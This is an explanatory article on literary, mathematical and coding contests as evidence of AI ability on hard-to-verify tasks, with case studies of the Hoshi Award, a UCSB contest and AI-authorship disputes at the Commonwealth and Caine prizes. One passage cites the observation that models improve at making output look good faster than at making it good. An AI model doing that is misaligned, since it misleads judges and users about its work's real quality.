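# Human-judged contests as evidence of AI progress on hard-to-verify tasks

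## Tasks without an automatic grader, and what official judging adds

Human-judged contests provide evidence about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do on tasks that software cannot grade. A computer can confirm in seconds that a program produces the right output, but people have to read a short story to decide whether it is moving, or an argument about free will to decide whether it succeeds. Literary juries, referees and professional examiners have judged some of the stories, essays, proofs and research papers produced by language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to instructions. Occasionally they have judged this work beside that of human entrants. Their verdicts are relevant to a dispute in AI forecasting over whether AI's fast progress in programming and mathematics extends to work that only experts can assess.

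### Verifiability as a matter of degree

A task is easy to verify if someone can check the result quickly and reliably. For example, a developer can prepare tests for a program that sorts a list of names, run them and learn at once whether the output is right. A task is hard to verify if no such check exists, so judging the result takes expertise or a long wait. To judge a philosophical essay, for example, a reader has to follow the argument, know the standard objections and decide whether the essay's replies to them work, and two competent readers may still disagree.

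In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train an AI on: people agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely matches the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions by quality. The sorting program has all of these except the ranking, since code either passes a test or fails it. The essay has at most the ranking, because a reader who can't describe a perfect essay can often say which of two essays is better.

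Most tasks fall somewhere between the sorting program and the essay in how easy they are to check, and preparation can make them easier. Wei points out that a competition mathematics problem becomes trivial to check with the answer key. But fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a new diet is good for people would take years. Preparation can make even essays somewhat easier to check. *What use is prompting if there's ASI* describes a checklist of 176 yes-or-no items that its author wrote so that software could score essays on a set subject.

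Automatic tests cover only part of what an experienced programmer wants from code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark in which AI systems fix real problems in open-source software and automatic tests decide whether they succeeded. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four developers who maintain three of the projects to review 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. METR does not present this as a fixed limit on what the systems can do, because they had no chance to revise their code after feedback, as a human contributor would.

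### Two ways in which an easy check helps

Models are easier to train on tasks that are easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and changes so that the behaviour behind high scores becomes more likely. Every attempt needs a score, and a training run involves far more attempts than people could read. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes this as practice, which a model can do if it can restart the task, make many attempts efficiently, and have an automatic process reward each one. Otherwise, developers must train the model to imitate human examples, or hope that skills learned on other tasks carry over. Karpathy thinks this is why AI progress on creative and strategic work lags behind progress on mathematics and code.

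Developers are trying to build substitutes for automatic graders. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys the use of rubrics (written lists of criteria, each scored separately) as a source of reward for open-ended tasks. It also describes Writing-Zero, a creative writing system whose reward comes from comparing two texts using stated writing principles. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trains a scoring model on published papers, peer-reviewed encyclopedia articles and prize-winning fiction to rank these above what current models write. A model trained to write more like past winners might please a literary prize jury more without improving in ways that the jury does not reward.

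The second benefit is feedback while the model is working. A model that can run tests can write code, see which tests fail, fix the code and try again, for days if its budget allows. An occasional bad decision does little harm, because the next round of tests exposes it. A model writing a philosophical essay can also revise repeatedly, but it can only use its own judgment to decide whether the new version is better, and that same judgment may have missed the mistake in the first place.

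### Greenblatt's hierarchy and estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, builds a hierarchy of tasks on these two benefits. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where "SWE" stands for software engineering, he distinguishes three levels:

1. Tasks that are easy and cheap to check, so that developers can train on the check and the model can also run it while working.
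2. Tasks that developers can readily check during training and evaluation, but that the model cannot easily check for itself.
3. Tasks that are harder to check for developers and model alike.

Competition mathematics, one of the cases in Kim, *Rethinking Verifiability*, is an example of the middle level. Developers have the correct answers during training, but the model has no answer key when it meets a new problem. Greenblatt's impression is that losing the ability to check their own work hurts models much more than developers then losing theirs as well. If he is right, a learned reward for essays helps less than one might hope, because it gives developers something to train on but doesn't give the model a dependable way to check its own work. It would help more if the scorer were good enough for the model to use while drafting.

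His estimates concern the time horizon, a measure METR introduced, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he thought the horizon of publicly available models on 1 March 2026 was between a month and several years. That is about 20 times their horizon on METR's own suite of tasks. He had expected a factor of about four, and he regards a factor well above 100 as plausible. He puts the horizon for a 90% success rate much lower.

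Part of the evidence is his own trial of an AI system on two software projects that he estimated would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. With an hour or two of written guidance at the start and occasional reminders, the system did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. He also gave it a hard AI research task that depended on finding good ideas but had a result that was easy to check. It made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on that task. He withheld the details of these tasks, so outsiders cannot repeat the trial.

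A public benchmark supports the software half of this account. The research organisation Epoch AI developed *MirrorCode* with METR to test whether models can rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The original programs are open source, and some were probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that it did not dominate the results, but could not rule out that it contributed.

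It is less clear how much of the 20-fold gap comes from checking. A commenter under the Alignment Forum version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* objected that such projects also split easily into small pieces. Members of a large team could each fix a failing test and leave, knowing little about the whole project. The horizon might be a few days or a week if measured by how long each member would need to stay. Greenblatt broadly agreed, and added that even a short horizon could have large practical effects. If anything, the objection makes the outlook worse for essays and stories. Fifty people would struggle to improve an essay by each revising one paragraph without knowing the argument, so an essay may lack both an automatic check and an easy division of labour.

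Greenblatt also reports that models have poor "taste" and "judgment" in many domains, by which he means the ability to make good decisions when the answer is not straightforward. He thinks these improve substantially more slowly than general ability to carry out tasks. His tentative explanation is that taste comes mainly from pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, or from reinforcement learning in the same domain, and that it transfers poorly between domains. He estimates that pretraining progress is perhaps two to three times slower than overall AI progress. He bases these views on his experience working with the models, not on a measurement of taste, and he allows that unusually fast pretraining progress in 2026 could remove this limitation.

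### Partial progress behind a pass-or-fail verdict

*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people can miss improvement in models if they only ask whether the output is good enough to use. Someone who asks each new model for a research idea and rejects every one sees no change, even if each idea was closer to being usable than the last.

The researcher behind the post tested this point by giving 12 models, spanning three years of development, three attempts each at one task. The models had to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In that experiment, a small image-recognition network, the judge, learns to identify a handwritten digit from only six visible pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both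 choose their moves by searching through possible continuations of the game. A correct program must implement both the judge and the game. The researcher listed 14 requirements for the program and counted how many each attempt met.

GPT-3, the oldest model, started on the digit classifier but soon strayed from the task. GPT-3.5 defined the classifier correctly but failed on other parts, for example by not training it on sparse pixels. GPT-4 got neither the judge nor the game right, and GPT-4 Turbo left the difficult parts as empty functions. o1 built a genuine search and debate in one of three attempts. The programs from GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that gave the two opponents the same goal. From GPT-5 onwards, most attempts substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6. The ability seems to arrive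 with GPT-5 if attempts are scored only as pass or fail, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5.

A smooth improvement can look like a jump when an observer records only complete successes. Suppose a model meets each of 14 requirements with the same probability, independently of the others. At 80 per cent per requirement, it meets all 14 in about 4 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent the figure is 23 per cent, and at 98 per cent it is 75 per cent.

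The post also concludes that some tasks may now seem impossible to verify because models' attempts are bad. In 2023, attempts were so poor that a checker could barely have distinguished between them, and the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Once models produced partial solutions, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones.

The experiment is only suggestive evidence about essays or research taste, and the researcher offers it as a motivating example. It covers one task, and one person both wrote and applied the requirements. More importantly, the task was a piece of code with a known correct form, which is why a list of 14 requirements could capture it. It is in doubt whether anyone can write such a list for originality in philosophy. The experiment is also consistent with Greenblatt's claim that taste is improving slowly, since slow improvement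 can include years in which no output meets the standard.

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tested how well models reason about questions that experiment and proof cannot settle. Sixty per cent of the index compares models' ratings of philosophical and similar arguments with human researchers' ratings, and the rest tests logical consistency and decision theory. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the best model in August 2026 reached 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91. This is evidence of steady progress in a hard-to-verify domain, although a single researcher rated nearly all the arguments. The index covers how well models assess arguments and does not yet include how well they write them.

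A prize has the same weakness as the pass-or-fail count. It records that an entry cleared a bar but gives little information about how close the others came. AI entries may therefore be improving even if none has won, and a first win is weak evidence that they improved suddenly.

### Why a contest win attracts attention

People cite contests in arguments about AI for three understandable reasons. The judges usually have no stake in the developer's success. The organisers set the standard for human entrants, often long before anyone thought of entering a machine, so it is hard to accuse them of choosing a test that suits AI. The result is also public, so it can settle disagreements between people who do not trust each other's private impressions.

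Programming contests between people and AI models measure progress in a way that is unusually easy to grasp. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that Przemysław Dębiak narrowly won one division of a world championship in 2025, ahead of 11 other people and an OpenAI model. In 2026 the organisers chose a problem meant to favour humans, and OpenAI's entry finished far ahead of the human contestants. But software computes the scores in such contests, so they are among the easy-to-verify tasks.

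When software cannot score a task, people use a panel of human judges or a standard set for human work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have bet on whether AI systems will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if they can, and Brundage gives $20,000 if they cannot. In *Hurtling through 2026*, one of the milestones a forecaster set is a film of more than ten minutes, made from a one-paragraph prompt, that the forecaster could not easily tell from the shorts that film festivals accept. The forecaster, a self-described non-expert, decides whether a film meets that standard, and festival selectors are not involved.

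In official adjudication, a contest's own judges assess the work under its published rules and the organisers announce the result. When OpenAI tried the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, three former medallists graded each of its model's proofs instead, AFP reported. Those graders may have been strict and fair, but a developer that grades its own model chooses the graders and can withhold a poor result. Many groups also ran AI systems on the problems in the February 2026 trial of First Proof, a test built on unpublished research problems, but according to Nature the organisers did not officially verify the results and nobody could independently check that the systems had worked without human help.

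In a third situation, a jury gives a prize to an entry it believes a person wrote, and readers later allege that an AI wrote it. Although the verdict on the text is official, the AI's role is only alleged, so the prize cannot count as a confirmed AI success unless the entrant confesses or a record of the writing turns up.

Official judging also leaves some questions open. AFP quoted the Olympiad's president as warning that organisers could not verify how much computing power the AI models had used or whether people had been involved. An independent panel may also misjudge some kinds of work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls tasks "fuzzy" when they lack clear criteria and human judgment of them is systematically flawed. How far literary or philosophical judging shares that flaw depends on how reliable the judges are.

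### Five questions for every case

The contests and comparisons below have such different rules that knowing only whether the AI won or lost is almost useless. Readers can compare them by asking the same five questions about each.

1. Who made the work? The answer depends on its provenance, the record of how a text came about and how much of it a machine wrote. If a person planned a story, chose among drafts and rewrote the ending, a prize for it says something about the person and the model together. An AI detector, software that estimates whether a text is machine-written, offers only an estimate in place of such a record.

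2. What did the judges compare it with? The other entries form the field, and a win is only as impressive as the field is strong. First place among a few dozen casual entrants and first place among established professionals are different achievements, even if the two contests use identical rules.

3. Was the judging blind? Judges work blind when they do not know who or what produced each piece. A judge who knows that a story came from a machine may mark it down on principle, or may be generous because it is better than expected.

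4. How many attempts did someone make? Producing many texts and entering or reporting only the best gives an advantage known as a selection effect. If each story from a model has a 2 per cent chance of a prize, independently of the rest, a person who enters 50 of them has about a 64 per cent chance of winning at least one. A person who generates 50 and submits a favourite has added human taste to the machine's work.

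5. What did the organisers ask the judges to reward? A rubric favours an entry that covers every item. A pairwise comparison, in which the judge only says which of two works is better, leaves more room for overall impression. Impressions carry a particular risk with AI work: Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, observes that models seem to be getting better at making their output look good faster than at making it good, especially where checking is hard. A judge with twenty minutes per essay may reward the polish, while one whose instructions are to look for the weakest step in the argument has a better chance of finding it.

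## Literary contests that allow AI: the Hoshi Award and others

A few literary contests accept stories written with AI and ask entrants to explain how they used it, so their results come with some record of how the stories were made, which a reader cannot get from the prose alone. In *小説部門：講評*, the novelist 里見 (2025), a judge of a Kanazawa University prize for young writers, wrote that very few Japanese literary prizes seemed to allow generative AI. The main exception is the Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, a prize for very short science fiction, which has accepted work by machines since its first year.

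### How the Hoshi Award handles AI

The newspaper publisher Nikkei founded the Hoshi Award in 2013 in memory of Shinichi Hoshi, who wrote humorous science fiction stories that are a few pages long and usually end with a twist. The general division is open to amateurs and professionals and accepts stories of up to 10,000 Japanese characters. The winner of its top prize, the Grand Prix, receives one million yen. A junior division accepts stories by children.

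Hoshi's daughter said in Mail & Guardian's *If Dan Brown can write, so can robots* (2014) that the prize would consider work by computers, space aliens and animals. The rules ask any non-human entrant to name a guardian or agent whom the organisers can contact. In 2016 a Japanese research team entered stories that people and an AI system had written together. One passed the first round but did not reach the final. Dentsu-ho's *AI Novel Creation Project Reports on Submission to Nikkei's "Seiichi Hoshi Award"* (2016) describes a public meeting the team held about the attempt.

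The rules on AI became stricter as the tools spread. J-CAST News' *「募集要項が既にショートSF」星新一賞にネット驚き* (2022) quotes the rules for the 10th award: AI use would not affect the judging, the judges would not learn of it during judging, and the organisers might ask entrants to explain it. For the 11th award, the organisers had Kamome Ashizawa, who had won a prize at the 9th with an AI-assisted story, draft fuller conditions.

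*Écrire avec une IA* (Bouhadjera, 2026) sets out the conditions for the 13th Hoshi Award. Entrants had to declare AI use on the entry form and keep their prompts (the instructions they gave the model) and the text it generated. They could not put an author's name or a protected work's title in a prompt, or use a model trained without permission on one author's work. They had to add to and alter any generated passages they submitted. Nikkei could withdraw the prize from a winner who had hidden AI use.

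The general rules still allowed non-human entrants, but the condition about unchanged passages meant that the 13th award could not be a clean test of machine writing unless an entrant broke the rules.

Science fiction writers and critics narrow the entries in several preliminary rounds, and a final panel chooses the winners. The 2026 panel had six members: the cell biologist Yoshinori Osumi, a non-fiction writer, a manga artist, a professor who also writes and translates fiction, a Nikkei journalist, and Hitoshi Matsubara, an engineering professor who had spoken at the 2016 team's meeting. The judges receive no personal information about entrants.

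Nikkei also limited each person to one entry for the 13th award, which restricts one kind of selection effect. Ashizawa, who won before that limit, made 101 stories with AI in three weeks, according to *Award-Winning AI Literature*, Yu's list of prizes given to works that involved AI. Ashizawa wrote most of the winning story, with a little help from AI, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated. HeadTopics' *AIも歓迎「星新一賞」終了* (2026) reports that the award received 114 AI-assisted entries that year, up from at most a dozen or so a year before then. If Ashizawa entered all 101, one person accounted for most of that increase, and the winning story had the least machine text of the 101. Under the later limit, an entrant can still generate a hundred stories but has to choose one to submit.

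### What the 2026 winners did with AI

Nikkei announced the results of the 13th Hoshi Award in February 2026 in *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏*. The two divisions received 2,107 entries, and the organisers counted 491 of them as partly created by AI. The year before, they counted 93 of 1,657. Entries without recognised AI use therefore rose by 52, from 1,564 to 1,616, while AI-assisted entries rose by 398. Three of the four winners in the general division, including the Grand Prix winner, had used AI somewhere in their work.

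That winner was "Genome Tower" by Shamizui, in which a virus researcher writes to a former teacher about trying to save his wife with a drug that destroys all viruses. Yu reports that the AI use Shamizui disclosed was apparently limited to inventing the name of a fictional disease. If so, a person devised the plot and wrote the prose, but the organisers still counted the story in their AI total.

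The other two seem to have used AI much more. En Shijima, who wrote "Parallel Self-Mediation Co., Ltd.", said that working with AI felt more like choosing than writing. That suggests the model proposed much of the material, but it doesn't show how many proposals Shijima rejected or how much of the final wording came from the model.

Rino Takinouchi gave a fuller account of "Erinnerung", saying that ChatGPT produced the first material. Takinouchi then corrected confused pronouns, replaced dated phrases, repaired broken logic, changed the title and ending, and added the passages about CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool. This is the clearest case of machine-written prose contributing to a Hoshi prize. But the draft lacked two basic requirements of a story, keeping track of who is speaking and making events follow from one another, and Takinouchi had to supply them.

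Very short speculative stories may suit this way of working. Bouhadjera points out that they often depend on one strong idea, a paradoxical situation or a final reversal, and that a model can quickly produce many variants of each. A writer with good judgment can look through fifty premises in an afternoon and develop the best. Bouhadjera also reports that the judges admitted finding it hard to tell human stories from those written by or with AI.

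### Could three of four be chance?

AI users wrote under a quarter of the entries but three of the four winning stories in the general division. If AI use made no difference to an entry's chances, the four winners would in effect be drawn at random from all the entries, and each would be an AI user with probability p = 491/2,107, or about 0.233.

- The chance that exactly three of the four are AI users is 4 × p³ × (1 − p), or about 3.9 per cent. The 4 is there because any one of the four winners could be the exception.
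- The chance that all four are AI users is p⁴, or about 0.3 per cent.

Together these give about 4.2 per cent. This is below the 5 per cent threshold that researchers often use for statistical significance, but the 2026 result is weak evidence that AI helps people write better stories, because small changes in the assumptions change the figure a great deal.

The 491 AI-assisted entries come from both divisions, but the four winners are all from the general division, which had 1,923 entries. If all 491 were in that division, they made up 25.5 per cent of its entries, and the chance of three or more AI-assisted winners rises to 5.4 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

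Undeclared use could matter far more. A writer who asked a chatbot for a title may not have thought it worth declaring, and one who used a lot of AI may have wanted to avoid the conditions attached to it. Other Japanese prizes give a rough idea of how common AI use has become. The South Korean journalist 김 (2026), in *AI가 쓴 소설 쏟아져"⋯日 신인문학상 '존폐 위기'*, relays a Nikkei report that the publisher Hayakawa received 1,012 entries for its science fiction contest, against about 400 in a normal year. Someone at the publisher guessed that at least two or three in ten used generative AI, though nobody could check. The chance figure depends on the true share of AI users in the following way:

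| True share of AI users among entries | Chance that at least three of four winners are AI users |
|---|---|
| 23.3% (the organisers' count, both divisions) | 4.2% |
| 25.5% (all 491 in the general division) | 5.4% |
| 30% | 8.4% |
| 40% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 31.3% |

If half of all entrants had used AI in some way, three AI users among four winners would be unremarkable.

The calculation also treats using AI to name a disease the same as using it to draft a whole story. Excluding "Genome Tower", whose AI use was trivial, leaves two AI-assisted winners. Trivial cases would also have to be excluded from the 491, but the organisers' total does not separate them. Two or more winners with heavy AI use would occur by chance 23 per cent of the time if all 491 had used AI heavily, and about 7 per cent of the time if half had.

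Even if AI users still did well after all these adjustments, the reason would be unclear. Because they chose to use AI, they may differ from other entrants in ways that affect their chances. People who follow a page of conditions and keep all their prompts may be more committed than the average entrant. People with a technical background may be more likely both to use AI and to write the kind of science fiction the award looks for. AI may also attract many casual entrants, in which case the raw share could understate how well skilled users do. Separating these possibilities would take an experiment that randomly assigns which writers may use AI.

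Finally, the striking 2026 result prompted the calculation, which people would probably not have made after an ordinary year. The organisers classed one winner of the 12th award, Toh Katagiri, as AI-assisted. According to Yu, a fellow finalist recalls Katagiri telling the group that every sentence was Katagiri's own. If that award also had four general-division winners, the chance of at least one AI user among them by luck alone would be about 21 per cent.

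On 30 November 2026 the organisers announced in Nikkei's *トピックス* (2026) that the award would end with its 14th edition because it had largely fulfilled its original role. That edition received 2,725 entries, and the organisers plan to present the prizes in February 2027. The share of AI users among the winners will be a fairer test than the 2026 figure, since anyone can now state the prediction in advance.

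### The Santa Barbara contest

In spring 2024 the Mind and Machine centre at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), ran a contest that separated work made by people, by AI and by both. All the university's students could enter short stories, art or music, with a $700 prize in each category. Park (2026), in *Creative Writing and AI*, describes the short story competition, for which she was head judge. Entrants documented in a separate file how they had made their work. The three judges read the stories without these files, took notes independently, then met to discuss their lists and add up their scores. They learned how each story had been made only after they had chosen the winner.

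All three categories could win, so entrants had little reason to lie in their files about using AI. That is an advantage over contests that ban or restrict AI, where an entrant who admits using it may lose a prize.

The judges met before reading the stories to discuss what they expected. Park says they almost immediately began talking about contests between people and machines, such as Garry Kasparov's chess match against IBM's Deep Blue. They wondered whether machine stories would be clumsy and robotic, and whether the judges could recognise them. They also hoped for a literary equivalent of "move 37", which astonished expert players when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016.

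There were 41 stories: 16 by people alone, 4 by machines alone, and 21 by people working with AI. All four machine-only stories finished in the middle of the ranking. The winner, "Stargazers" by Rachel Chang, was written with AI.

The judges were also wrong about at least one story's origin. All three felt certain before they opened the files that "Being Ashore Is a Trap", which has a detective among sea creatures and some odd phrasing, involved a lot of AI. A student had spent 15 to 30 hours writing it without AI. "Echoes of Steel and Flesh", which sounded more natural to Park, was entirely machine-generated, and its entrant had spent less than an hour on it.

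The judges confidently misjudged one striking story, but Park doesn't report how often they guessed correctly across all 41 stories, so their overall accuracy could have been anywhere from poor to fairly good. This is too little evidence for her conclusion that telling human from machine work is "virtually impossible". Her finding about quality is firmer, because the judges scored the stories before they knew which were machine-written. In early 2024, a model could produce a story in minutes that experienced readers ranked above some students' work.

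However, the field of entrants was weak. Most had been writing creatively for less than a year, and Park found that most of the stories, human and machine alike, followed a familiar pattern of good against evil, with a lesson and a neat resolution. She thought none of them opened up a new form. She thinks the machine stories did respectably because models are good at what ordinary marking schemes reward, such as tidy organisation and realistic dialogue.

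We can learn very little from the winner's category. If every story had an equal chance, collaborations would win about half the time, since they made up 21 of the 41 entries. Machine-only stories would win only about one time in ten, so their failure to win is just as uninformative. All four machine-only stories finished in the middle, which is more interesting. Four stories are too few to establish a pattern, but these placings are consistent with a writer that is reliably competent and seldom exceptional.

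Chang asked Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time, what a robot would find interesting about stargazing, and built a plot from the answers. She wrote the draft herself in a mixture of Chinese and English, had the model translate it into English, and revised the result. She also asked the model to expand descriptions of the scenery and to describe the robot's changes of emotion in a mechanical tone. The model therefore supplied some ideas and much of the English wording, while Chang plotted and drafted the story and decided what to keep. Many of the writers' collaborations with AI took longer than the judges had expected, because the writers spent time refining prompts, correcting mistakes and choosing between versions.

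### The second prize in Jiangsu

A contest in the Chinese province of Jiangsu comes closer to testing a model on its own. In 2023 Shen Yang entered "The Land of Machine Memories" in a popular science and science fiction competition for young people. Yu reports that an AI system generated the title, prose, illustrations and pen name over 66 rounds of prompting. The organiser had invited Shen to take part and did not tell the judges about the experiment. The story won a second prize.

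The judging was therefore blind, and the AI's role is known rather than merely alleged. Shen still gave the AI a lot of direction, since each of the 66 rounds was a chance to reject a passage or ask for something better. But unlike the Hoshi winners, Shen left the writing of the prose to the AI.

A provincial association ran the contest, though people often describe the result as AI winning a national literary prize. Of roughly 200 entries, 90 (about 45 per cent) won an award, and 18 (about 9 per cent) shared second prize. In the general division of the 2026 Hoshi Award, by comparison, four of 1,923 stories won, or about one in 480.

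The verdict is still some evidence, because judges who did not know they were reading machine prose put it above the 110 or so entries that won nothing and above those that won lesser awards. A fluent, well-organised story with no serious faults could be expected to do roughly that well in a contest for young people. The result fits the middling scores in Santa Barbara fairly well, particularly if Shen's prompting improved the draft. Neither contest shows that a model could have beaten established writers.

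### Wins with more machine text, and with less

A Japanese web novel is a stronger example of mostly machine-written fiction winning a top prize. In 2025 the publishing platform AlphaPolis gave the Grand Prize of its 18th fantasy novel award to a story about a hero whose skill is tidying up. It also won the readers' prize. The author said that generative AI had produced a large majority of the novel. Infobae's *Premian una novela hecha con IA y luego cancelan su venta* (2026) reports that the rules did not forbid this. AlphaPolis let the author keep the 500,000 yen but cancelled the printed book and the manga adaptation, and then banned the use of AI as the main writing tool in its contests.

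A jury and the reading public both preferred a mostly AI-written novel to its rivals, and the cancellation does not change their judgment of the text. The win is evidence that such a novel can satisfy readers of popular web fiction, who may care more about an appealing premise and steady pace than about style. How much credit the model deserves depends on how many drafts the author discarded and what the smaller, human-written part of the text contributed.

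An older Slovak case shows that even a weak model can contribute to a prize-winning book when people select from its output. Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák trained GPT-2, an early language model that is very weak by present standards, on 2,108 Slovak works. They selected from its poems, edited them lightly and published them under the name Liza Gennart. In 2021 the collection won an annual Slovak prize for the best original book of poetry. GPT-2 could not have sustained a coherent short story, but a poem can be brief and can benefit from strangeness, and two people with good taste could discard the poems that failed.

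At the other extreme, some prize-winning works include AI mainly as part of their subject. Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most prestigious literary awards, for *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. She first guessed that about 5 per cent of the novel involved ChatGPT, then reduced this to about one page in 143. She consulted the chatbot when writing the replies of an AI system in the story. Yana Vagner's "30–70", which won a Russian short story prize in 2025, opens with her prompt to an AI assistant and its answer. Neither prize is much evidence of whether a model can write good fiction, because the AI text in both works is meant to sound like AI.

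*Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, by Dancey-Downs, describes the Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, a French contest that opened in October 2026 exclusively for fiction written by language models. Entrants must submit their prompts and describe their process, which should provide unusually good evidence of how the winning book was made. But because every entry is machine-written, the jury's choice will not show how the winner compares with a novel by a person.

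## Prize-winning stories suspected of being AI-written

Most literary prizes assume that a person wrote each entry and do not record how it was written. In 2026, readers with AI detectors accused the winners of several such prizes of using AI, and the organisers had to work out how the winners had written their entries. A confirmed case could be stronger evidence of AI's literary ability than a win in a contest that permits AI, because the competing entries are better and the judges thought they were reading human work. In the two cases described most fully below, the organisers concluded that the authors had not used AI.

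### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Foundation started its prize for unpublished short stories in 2012. Entry is free and open to writers from the Commonwealth's 56 member states. Each regional winner receives £2,500 and the overall winner receives £5,000, according to Newswav's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize* (2026).

Under the rules in the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, readers first judge the entries blind over several rounds and pass a longlist of 200 to a panel made up of a chair and one judge from each of five regions. The panel chooses a shortlist of about 25 stories, then five regional winners, then one overall winner. In 2026 there were 7,806 entries, of which fewer than 200 reached the longlist and 25 the shortlist, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Longlisted stories for the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story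 Prize* (2026). The novelist Louise Doughty chaired the panel. About one entry in 1,560 won a regional prize, whereas one in 480 won in the Hoshi Award's general division.

The foundation announced the regional winners in May, and the literary magazine Granta published their stories. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad. The judges called its language "precise yet richly evocative", according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*.

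Nabeel Qureshi, a writer who runs a software company, read the story on Granta's website and wrote on the social network X that he believed an AI had produced it. He gave his reasons in the New Statesman. The story repeatedly uses the patterns "not A but B" and "not A, not B, but C", which chatbots overuse. Its similes sound meaningful but become odder on reflection, as in "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". It also mentions humming, which Qureshi had noticed in a story by an OpenAI model. The AI detector Pangram labelled the text "100% AI written".

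The stylistic evidence is weak by itself. Models learned these habits from human prose, and a writer may use an odd simile on purpose. The judges in Santa Barbara were just as confident that AI had written a story with odd phrasing, but a student had spent 15 to 30 hours writing it. The accusation therefore depends mostly on the Pangram result.

Pangram also labelled a second regional winner's story fully AI-generated, a third partly AI-generated, and the other two human-written. The claim that AI won three of the five awards is based on these results. None of the authors has said they used AI, and the foundation rejected the claim after a review.

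### How the Commonwealth case ended

Nazir insisted that the story was his own work. On 19 May the foundation's director-general, Razmi Farook, replied to the accusations in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026). Farook wrote that all the shortlisted writers had said they had not used AI, and that the foundation had accepted this after consulting them further. The foundation had not used AI detectors, because they make mistakes and because giving them unpublished stories raises problems of consent and ownership. Until there was a reliable way to detect AI use, the prize would have to "operate on the principle of trust".

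Qureshi objected that the foundation could not have confirmed anything by asking the writers. He also wrote that entrants had to affirm that they had written without AI assistance, but Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* states that the entry rules had no clause on AI. According to the foundation, the rules required an entrant's own original work and the shortlisted writers gave a separate assurance about AI, which partly reconciles the two claims.

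Granta made its own enquiry by asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Claude's reply was that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). Many people mocked Granta for relying on a chatbot. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, later found that the best models now recognise AI prose about as well as Pangram does. Their results support the general method of asking a model, but they did not test the reliability of Claude's reply in May.

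The foundation then investigated more thoroughly. On 22 June, Farook wrote in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the foundation had discussed the creative process with every regional winner and examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. It was satisfied that none had used AI to write the winning stories. At the start of July, the foundation named Nazir the overall winner. Tashfia (2026) reports in *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* that Granta had by then ended its long partnership with the prize.

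Nazir said he had written six or seven drafts, often dictating to his phone and refining each line before moving on. The documents from the review are better evidence than the assurances in May, because they could have contradicted him. But the foundation was investigating its own prize. Farook's statement lists the kinds of evidence the foundation examined but doesn't describe the drafts of any story, so outsiders can't judge how strongly those drafts supported the conclusion.

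### The Caine Prize

The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the £10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing on 6 October 2026. His story, "The Blue Fighter", is about a father whose obsession with exotic fish pushes his family into financial difficulty.

Five days later The Atlantic published an article by the journalist Vauhini Vara headlined "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI". *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize Winner Rejects Claim He Used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Pangram had flagged the whole story except for an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI and said that the story drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic turmoil. He told people who thought the story too different from his earlier work that writers use more than one style and can improve a great deal in five years.

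The organisers spent a month reviewing the case. They interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts (Fleming, 2026, *African writing award probe finds 'no evidence' winning story was AI generated*). Metadata is information stored with a document, such as when it was created and last changed. The reviewers also read emails and spoke to the poet whose work had inspired the story, and they gave no weight to AI detectors, according to Briefly News' *Difficult Conversation*.

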